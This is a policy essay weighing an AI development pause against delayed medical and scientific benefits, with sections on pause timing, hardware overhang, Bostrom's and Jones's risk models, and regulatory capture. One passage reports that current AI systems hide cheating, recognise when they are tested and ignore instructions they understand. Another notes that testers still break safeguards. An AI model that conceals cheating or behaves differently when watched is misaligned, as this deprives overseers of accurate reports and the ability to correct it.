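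The evidence on safeguards is equally mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's testers need much longer to break them than they once did, but they still succeed. Gan also cites Amodei's view that safety research is much more productive with today's AI models than it was a few years earlier. This is plausible, because the same models have sped up other research, but it does not provide a figure that a regulator could use.

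Developers could learn more by doing more safety research now. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Bengio and other researchers have asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

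More computing power would speed up safety research less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn at the usual level of computing power doesn't require any dedicated to safety, for example because it comes from studying systems already in use. The other half grows with computing power, but with diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 100% makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. This favours a delay over a crash programme, since researchers would gain more from extra time than from many more machines.

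Still, developers could reduce the risk considerably without any delay. The companion paper considers diverting computing power from customers to safety, especially in the early months, while capabilities advance on their original schedule. If customers gave up 11.5% of the value of their service over the 18 months, a 75% risk would fall to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. Supporters of binding standards could cite this as a reason to require safety research before anyone considers a pause. But the remaining risk is large, and the estimate relies on the same unmeasured productivity.

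Whether customers should give up computing power depends on whether they can use what capability research no longer needs at the end of the period. If they can, any delay in reaching that point deprives them of a lot of computing power, and taking some from them early on does less harm than slowing the research. If they cannot, capability research should contribute too. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to things other than serving paying customers. When a company spends that much on its own work, taking computing power from capability research harms customers less.

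### Whether to pause early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in AI development, when AI systems could help more with safety research. Researchers might also find problems in stronger systems that weaker ones do not have. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very powerful systems, but they conclude that development should stop before anyone builds them.

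Early safety research protects people for longer. In Gan's main case, an extra month of research at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds, and after about 16 of the 18 months, an extra month does more harm than good. By then the system in use is already dangerous, and little of the period remains in which new knowledge could help. This counts against waiting for unmistakable evidence of danger, which might arrive after a pause has stopped being useful. But Gan does not count any danger after the period ends, and late research would be worth more if the danger continued.

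Gan also tested what would happen if safety research became three times as productive by the end. A 12-month pause still worked best at the start. Waiting helped noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also lost its value as capabilities rose. The best starting date then moved to the tenth month, and the risk after the pause was 27% instead of 30%. Under these assumptions, a government would lose little by pausing somewhat too early.

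Timing is not the only problem if early knowledge loses its value. If half of it is lost, Gan's plan of a year of safety research followed by development at the original pace can keep both promises only if productivity is at least 7% higher than assumed. Researchers might learn too little about strong systems from a year spent studying weak ones. Nobody knows how much of this knowledge carries over, but researchers could start to find out by testing whether methods developed on older models still work on newer ones.

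Current AI systems hide cheating, recognise when they are being tested and ignore instructions they understand, and developers have not found reliable remedies. A pause today would let researchers work on these faults without a new model arriving every few months. If they fixed these faults and found nothing else to learn from existing systems, the case for a longer pause would be weaker.

Governments also have practical reasons to start early. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or that developers might already have reached a more dangerous stage by the time people agreed AI had automated software engineering. Earlier rules would give officials experience and make later ones easier to adopt. But early limits mostly add time before that stage, and add less to the dangerous period after it. Which of these periods matters more depends on when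 the risk arises.

### Stored-up hardware and ideas

A pause might also make the next advance more sudden. If chipmakers kept producing chips during the pause, developers could afterwards train systems with far more computing power than before. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates this worry, known as hardware overhang, with a five-year ban that a government then lifts completely. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow fourfold in a one-year pause and about a thousandfold in five years.

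A sudden advance would leave safety researchers less time to study each new generation of systems, and society less time to adapt. If a pause merely replaced steady progress with a jump, people might be safer without it.

In the AI Impacts article, Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar catch-up growth in other technologies and found almost none. Land speed records showed some, but it did not last, and few people worked on the technology. The United States Navy may have grown in a similar way between the world wars, though for different reasons, and the navies of other great powers did not. The lack of precedents is a reason to doubt that overhang is a general law, but it is only weak evidence about AI, because few technologies have relied on an input that improves as quickly as AI chips while a government forbids its main use.

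Computing power would probably keep growing during a short pause. According to the companion paper, one frontier developer buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, so the machines would arrive even if it could not use them for training. During a long pause, the company might buy fewer machines, unless it needed them to run existing systems for customers.

More efficient methods could also accumulate during a ban on large training runs, because researchers could keep looking for them. But researchers need computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods depend on such experiments, so less computing power also means fewer new ideas. In its illustrative scenario, slower growth in computing power delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by four years, from 2029 to 2033. The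 forecast relied on the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every seven months. AI has since progressed much faster, so the dates are probably too late, but the link between experiments and ideas may still hold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that most improvements in methods so far have worked best at large scale. A better method might therefore achieve little until someone has enough computing power to use it. If a moratorium limits both hardware and training, this makes a sudden jump in AI capabilities less likely when it ends. If it limits only training, companies could stockpile hardware while researchers find better methods, then combine the two on the day it ends.

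In Gan's model, the jump in progress after a pause can reduce the total risk. If safety research is useless, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because companies later use their extra computing power to pass through the most dangerous stages faster. If the pause begins after about the thirteenth month, the danger of waiting outweighs that benefit. The result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles its monthly risk. If faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, an early pause could raise the risk.

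A government could avoid a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause by controlling how development resumes. Under Gan's main plan, companies would return to their original pace, even though they had the hardware to go faster, and use the spare computing power for safety. A moratorium could also end with a limit on training compute that rises in steps. Sanders's data centre bill would limit hardware but not research, whereas the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict both.

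An agreement between countries carries a further risk, because a country that secretly resumed development could also use the machines accumulated during the pause. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that as computing power grows during a pause, such a country could reach the frontier where development stopped sooner, leaving the others less time to respond. In one of his examples, the agreement remains workable for 18.9 months. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and considers the problem more serious for international agreements than for national rules, because the agreements could last much longer.

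## What a delay would cost in medicine and science

Slower development would also postpone any benefits of the delayed systems, and in medicine that could mean more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each day of delay would mean the deaths of people whom an earlier start would have saved. Their deaths are close to certain, whereas the catastrophe that a pause guards against might never happen. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette instead.

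### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom begins by comparing building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also supposes that if superintelligence went well, it would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

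Governments can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and people go on dying in the meantime. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose that launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the best wait is about eight months. Bostrom's results for some other cases are:

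| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If it achieves nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

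The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. For 8.2 billion people, that means about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people now alive are fairly young and will face high death rates only later. If the formula uses the actual rate of about 0.76%, the best wait in the 20% example is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true answer would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be years.

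The best wait also depends on how people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait Bostrom calculates for the same example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, he finds that they should launch at once.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after someone has built a system with human-level general intelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. The risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause is often 1.3 years, which is when the faster progress ends, so the result mostly restates the assumption. He advises moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by contrast,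 Gan found that a 12-month pause worked best at the start.

All these calculations count only people who are already alive. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that this approach is correct or the one he would endorse overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

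### How much risk growth and longer life could justify

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. A 2% risk would be as bad as losing 12%, so they should stop using the AI at once.

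As people grow richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point the gamble stops being worthwhile. That point depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. If it falls slowly, people should go on for 40 years, grow 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, as many economists prefer to assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

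Medical benefits raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. In a second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the technology. Under the more cautious assumption about money, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of 4.9%, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, growth of 10% justifies a risk of 29%. A lower death rate directly offsets a risk of death, whereas extra wealth adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich. The case for taking a large risk on AI therefore has to rest mainly on its potential health benefits.

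Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would deprive more people of a future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. But Jones compares developing AI with never developing it. After a temporary pause, most future generations would still get the longer lives, so the 91% figure is an argument against a permanent ban but has little bearing on a one-year delay. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

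### A break-even calculation

Suppose that mature AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year (an invented figure, about a tenth of all deaths) and that a one-year pause would postpone this by exactly one year. The delay would then lead to about 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. An event that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion people. The pause would therefore prevent as many deaths, on average, as the delay caused if it lowered the chance of such an event by about 0.07 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.93%.

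Other ways of counting give different thresholds:

| What the calculation counts | Fall in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Lives, with 6 million saved a year | 0.07 points |
| Years of life, if those saved would live another 10 years and the average person 40 | 0.02 points |
| Lives, if AI would prevent nearly all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 points |
| Lives, with 6 million saved a year and 100 billion future people who would never exist after extinction | 0.006 points |

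People also have different stakes in the timing. A healthy 20-year-old can wait a decade at little risk, but Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore move faster.

These thresholds are far smaller than the reductions in risk that supporters of a pause hope for. The AI Futures Project, for example, guessed that safety rules could cut a 75% risk to 40%. But someone who puts the total risk below 0.07% could not justify the pause in the first row even if it eliminated that risk. Neither could someone who expects the extra time to produce no useful safety research, however high the risk. If AI really could save so many people, the loss of life during a pause would also be fairly certain, so the size of the medical benefit matters as much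 as the size of the risk.

### What AI has done for patients so far

The clearest measured benefit is for psoriasis, a skin disease. According to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, the AI-designed pill zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients within 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for an approved rival. In two earlier trials, it completely cleared the skin of 33.4% and 25.2% of patients, compared with about 1% of those on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Takeda, which is developing the drug, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

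These trials were large and found a big effect, but they are weak evidence of the harm a pause would do. Psoriasis rarely kills. The drug already existed by January 2024, when Takeda's head of research discussed buying it for $4 billion, and today's frontier models were not used to design it.

Rentosertib is a better test of AI's promise because AI chose both the drug and the protein it acts on. It is being tested against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3, according to Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*. However, the researchers designed the trial mainly to check safety. Tong, in *AI drug startup touts promising advance in treating lung disease*, adds that several patients developed liver injury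 and a few got worse. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, began a 320-patient trial in September 2026 and expects it to run until the end of 2029.

Whether the FDA has approved any AI-designed drug depends on what counts as AI-designed. In September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib, a treatment for a cancer of the bile ducts, which came from a system that combines computer models with laboratory experiments. Tumours responded in 46% of 116 patients, but the trial had no comparison group. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), updated three weeks later, says that no drug discovered or designed by AI has received full approval. Other results are at an earlier stage. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a response rate of 40%, or two of five patients, for a new cancer drug at its highest dose.

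A drug candidate normally goes through a small trial for safety (Phase 1), a medium-sized one that looks for a benefit (Phase 2) and a large one to confirm it (Phase 3). AI seems to help with Phase 1. A 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, well above the industry average, but only 40% passed Phase 2, about the same as other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a more favourable recent comparison for Phase 2, in which 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advanced, against 29% across the industry. The samples are small. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count in which only eight AI-enabled drugs had completed Phase 2, so one more success would raise the rate by 12.5 points.

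According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), Insilico's own chief scientist, Ren Feng, said in September that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, because too few had reached the late stages. In the same article, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt says that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients. So far, AI has sped up the search for drugs worth testing, but nobody has yet measured a fall in deaths that would support a figure like 6 million a year.

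### Power in mathematics, and in codebreaking

AI's record in mathematics is another reason to expect a great deal from future systems. A mathematician at Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Common Dreams reported in November 2026. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it did not properly credit the earlier human work behind it. In computer science, OpenAI's AI refuted the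 Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Researchers had based many other results on it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that a Claude model had found the central method without human help.

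People had worked on some of these problems for decades, and a system that can solve them might also find ideas in biology that human researchers have missed. But a computer can check a proof, often within hours, and can give the model immediate feedback on whether an attempt has failed. Finding out whether a drug works requires testing it in patients, which may take months or years. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can generate original ideas, but much weaker evidence that it can produce cures quickly.

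The same ability can also do damage. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency agrees and has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies are withholding their methods and have moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027. Criminals who found such a weakness first would not have told anyone. Biology has a similar problem, since the knowledge an AI system needs to design a treatment for a virus may also show how to make the virus more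 dangerous.

### From slower AI to slower cures

A pause in AI development delays a cure only if the cure depends on a model that nobody has built yet. Designing a drug also takes up only a small part of the time needed to get it to patients. Insilico's chief executive estimates that companies normally need four and a half years to find a candidate ready for human trials, and his company took 18 months to find rentosertib. After that, he told Tong, "The speed of traffic is the same for everybody". Amodei says a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through regulation in the United States or Europe. Even if a new model designed a perfect drug tomorrow, the drug would probably come too late for anyone who will die within the next few years.

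A pause in AI development could delay new treatments even though drug trials are long. If every drug needs eight years of testing, a drug that scientists discover a year late reaches patients a year late. The delay would be smaller if there were already a queue for testing, because the extra candidates would have had to wait anyway. Amodei expects such a queue, warning that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions of whether a drug is poisonous, and to let researchers replace some untreated patients in a trial with existing data.

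If those reforms succeed, a pause in AI development will set medicine back further, because fewer drugs will be waiting for trials. In autumn 2026, regulators in the United States announced measures to speed up trials. Companies are also trying to predict trial results by simulating patients. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that one start-up had correctly forecast the results of five of six prominent trials. This is promising, although someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in nine. Only about 12% of drug candidates win approval, a share that has changed little in decades, so even a modest improvement in choosing them could help many patients.

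Most moratorium proposals would also leave existing models in use. Drug companies have hardly begun to apply the models of 2026, and the medicines now in late trials came from older software. Researchers could spend years working through what today's systems make possible. Their progress would slow only when they reached a problem that needed a stronger model.

Specialised tools could also keep improving. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is not a general-purpose system. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes exceptions for such tools. Very large biology models are a harder case, because the treaty limits the number of operations used in training regardless of a model's purpose, and a model that designs proteins might also help someone design a toxin. An exemption for medicine would therefore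 need its own safety tests.

Supporters of rapid development can reply that the largest gains may come from the systems a ban would stop. Current AI tools have not clearly raised the success rate in Phase 2 trials, where a drug must first show that it helps. Raising it reliably may require AI that understands the whole human body far better than any researcher does. Bostrom's 1,400-year lives require something much more powerful than a better AlphaFold. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty forgoes beneficial capabilities, but they think the alternative is worse.

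There is no evidence yet that superintelligence would cure ageing, and some diseases may be impossible to cure with any amount of intelligence. Jones also observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same scenarios where it brings enormous gains. Anyone who expects AI to solve medical problems within a few years that have gone unsolved for centuries cannot easily assume that it would be simple to control.

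Medical progress with weaker tools would also make waiting less deadly. Bostrom gives the example of a medical advance, achieved without superintelligence, that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. This is a good argument for exempting medical tools from any moratorium, since they save lives during the halt and would reduce the deaths from extending it.

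### The loss under a standard, a short pause and a ban

The invented figure of 6 million lives a year also allows a rough comparison of policies. The last column is based instead on the assumption that AI would prevent nearly all deaths. Both columns assume that medical progress is delayed by as long as AI is, so their figures are close to the worst case.

| Policy | Deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, at 6 million a year | Fall in risk needed, at 6 million a year | Fall in risk needed, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths |
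|---|---|---|---|
| Standard that adds three months | 1.5 million | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |
| One-year pause | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.8 points |
| Five-year pause | 30 million | 0.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Ban that lasts 30 years | 180 million | 2.2 points | 23 points |

A standard causes the least delay if developers can work on the next model while evaluators test the last one. If each model must pass before work on its successor begins, the delays add up, and four generations with three months of testing each would take an extra year. Developers could also provide resources for safety work without delaying any new capability, such as through Gan's option of taking some computing power from customers.

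Unlike a fixed pause, a standard can make the length of a delay depend on test results. Bostrom models a developer that launches soon when tests go well and waits longer when they go badly. This gives a better outcome than choosing a date without tests in all eight of his scenarios, but by at most about 4%. He accepts that such a rule might in theory be better than an outright ban but doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria. Poor tests would also weaken the advantage, since a developer might wait months for a result and learn little about the danger.

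The longer a ban lasts, the more deaths it causes by delaying medical advances, but the number of lives it can save is limited by the risk that AI posed in the first place. If that risk is 10%, removing it saves 820 million lives on average. If AI would have prevented 6 million deaths a year, a ban could last about 137 years before the lives lost equaled the lives saved. If AI would have prevented nearly all deaths, that would take 13 years. Two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about a long ban because one of them expects AI to prevent far more deaths. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a longer ban, provided that it eventually ended.

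A short pause might not stay short. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Each time a pause was due to expire, another year of safety research could seem worth the delay. Most of the people deciding would be neither very old nor very ill, so they would personally lose little by waiting, and the patients who needed a cure soonest might have the least say.

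## Regulatory capture and political abuse

The companies covered by AI policy have both the money and the motive to influence it. A rule on frontier models could be worth billions of dollars to a few developers but only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the developers will hire lobbyists and most other people will do nothing. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. A government can also abuse its power over AI companies to help its friends or punish its critics.

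### How capture works

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which describes regulation as something that industries seek and politicians supply. The state can ban a competitor's product or make it more expensive to sell, which a company cannot do by itself. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that Stigler rejected the belief that regulation exists only to correct market failures. He thought that the industry usually acquires it and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A critique published in ProMarket fifty years later says that he overclaimed. Companies do spend heavily to defeat some rules.

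*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, in which capture occurs when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Successful lobbying for a dangerously weak law therefore counts as capture, but lobbying for a good law does not.

The best-known mechanism is the fixed cost of compliance, which burdens the largest firms least. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples: the FDA's proof requirements for new drugs, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Most AI safety laws exempt small developers, so the burden would fall on medium-sized challengers just above the exemption threshold.

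Large firms can also benefit by helping to write the rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices made into law, because it would then pay little extra while its competitors had to catch up.

Staff who move between government and industry take their contacts with them. Wei and colleagues cite a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, though that does not prove that the aide arranged the second seat. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much such moves mattered in AI policy, but several expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret.

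Regulators depend on the companies they regulate for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. A former staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

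### Meat inspection in 1906

People who warn of capture often cite the 1906 federal meat inspection law. Congress passed it within months of the publication of Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Malone News (2026), a partisan blog, says the large packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them regain European markets. In 1906 they persuaded Congress to keep the Treasury paying for the inspectors, while their smaller competitors had to meet the federal requirements too.

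Other accounts suggest the packers were less powerful. *In Roosevelt's Name We Bust Trusts*, by an FDA historian (Junod, 2005), opens with a question from the period: if Chicago's slaughterhouses were so clean, why did they object so strongly to permanent inspection? Research by the economist Patrick Newman, described in Legal History Blog (2018), finds that the Chicago packers were only one of many groups that shaped federal meat inspection, along with rival packers, cattlemen, railroads, local butchers, journalists and officials.

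The packers changed who paid for the law, though they apparently did not create the demand for it. AI companies could similarly influence the details of an AI law so that it favours the largest developers, even if public fear of AI is sincere.

### Sacks, Anthropic and the "DMV for AI"

Since 2025, David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. That May, he said fears of superintelligence and job losses were legitimate, but that the company exaggerated them to serve an agenda. In October, according to Freedom Bunker, he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. Anthropic disputes this and points out that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers.

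The exemption deals well with the concern about start-ups, but a company big enough to challenge Anthropic would have to follow the rules. It could probably afford to. One economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A long wait for approval would harm a challenger more than the cost of complying.

Sacks's main complaint about an oversight body backed by Amodei and Demis Hassabis is that it would cause delay. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to work on the governance of advanced AI, and his team has been planning a standard-setting body run as a public-private partnership. Its supporters compare it to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks called the "self-regulating" part a fig leaf for a new government regulator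 that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would let China win and become "pure regulatory capture".

Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, has nearly the opposite objection. She welcomes Amodei's call to slow down but thinks Hassabis's plan would give AI companies too much influence over how the body is run, financed and organised. She argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk society should accept, and she wants an independent public institution with its own experts.

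Sacks fears that the body would be a government agency in all but name, while Ramos fears that it would be run by and for the industry. Who is right will depend on who appoints the board, who pays the staff, and whether a public authority can overrule the body's decisions. Ramos's fear would be justified if companies funded the body and the government could not overrule it. If the body could also block a new company's model, much of Sacks's fear would be justified too.

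### Who checks the evaluators

In a September 2026 post that Townhall reprinted, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He also objected to using the same evaluators to police competitors that were not at the frontier. Malone News says that a foundation that holds Anthropic shares funds much AI safety research, and that the foundation's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

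These ties are a reason for disclosure, but they do not show that METR has changed a finding to please anyone. It has published an investigation of OpenAI's July break-in, and it admitted that readers had to take too much in its Anthropic report on trust. A more ordinary danger is that an evaluator may soften a report to keep its access to a company's models, since a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

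A legal right of access would remove that pressure. Illinois's ban on financial links between auditors and developers would cover shares and bonuses, but not shared funders, friendships or hopes of a future job. Ramos asks how anyone would select the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants. Random assignment by an agency, which Anthropic suggested in June, is a partial answer. It would help much less if nearly all the qualified evaluators came from the same small community.

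### Weak rules that displace strong ones

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn of a different kind of capture in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and think weak regulation can be as harmful as none. They fear a federal law that requires companies to disclose some information and forbids states to ask for more. Companies would get a reputation for responsibility and could carry on as before.

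Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington State then passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban. Brennan and colleagues also contrast Altman's testimony to Congress that regulation was "essential" with OpenAI's lobbying, fifteen months later, against a minor safety provision in SB 1047.

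They wrote this in response to an article in which Amodei called for federal transparency rules. By November 2026, he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, which would avoid the outcome they feared. OpenAI's blueprint would displace state laws on the same risks, so it is much closer to that outcome.

### Evidence on influence and spending

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss and how they see it) as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and companies' control of information in nine. Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing.

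Most of the experts also did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The study also predates the laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026, so it cannot settle the argument about Anthropic. Still, the experts were worried about something quite different from what "capture" now usually means in public debate.

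*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), also reports 249 signs of corporate influence in 100 articles published around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation or is mere red tape. But a company can sincerely believe such a claim, and it may sometimes be true, so counting these claims doesn't measure how often they corrupt policy.

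Federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, and companies might capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested this possibility by extracting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. It could not measure private meetings, where a company may have much more influence.

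Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% in 2023 and industry employed 85% of them. They add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Campaign spending has also grown. According to Malone News, Anthropic gave $20 million to the political group Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. By September, its employees had given about $12 million in the 2026 election cycle, compared with $220,000 in the entire previous cycle. Other AI donors backed the opposing side. When Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress, a group funded by AI billionaires spent more than $1 million attacking him, and Anthropic's political arm spent $450,000 defending him.

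This fits Stigler's theory badly in one respect, because companies in the industry are paying for opposite outcomes. Their rivalry might expose weak arguments on both sides. But whichever side wins, the legislators who write the rules may owe their election partly to a company that the rules will cover.

### Whether a moratorium escapes capture

A moratorium seems harder to capture than a detailed standard, since it leaves fewer details to negotiate. Ramos thinks a slowdown called by the government would also avoid the mistrust that an industry initiative creates. But a freeze can protect the companies that already have the best models, which could keep selling those models while the law stopped competitors from training better ones.

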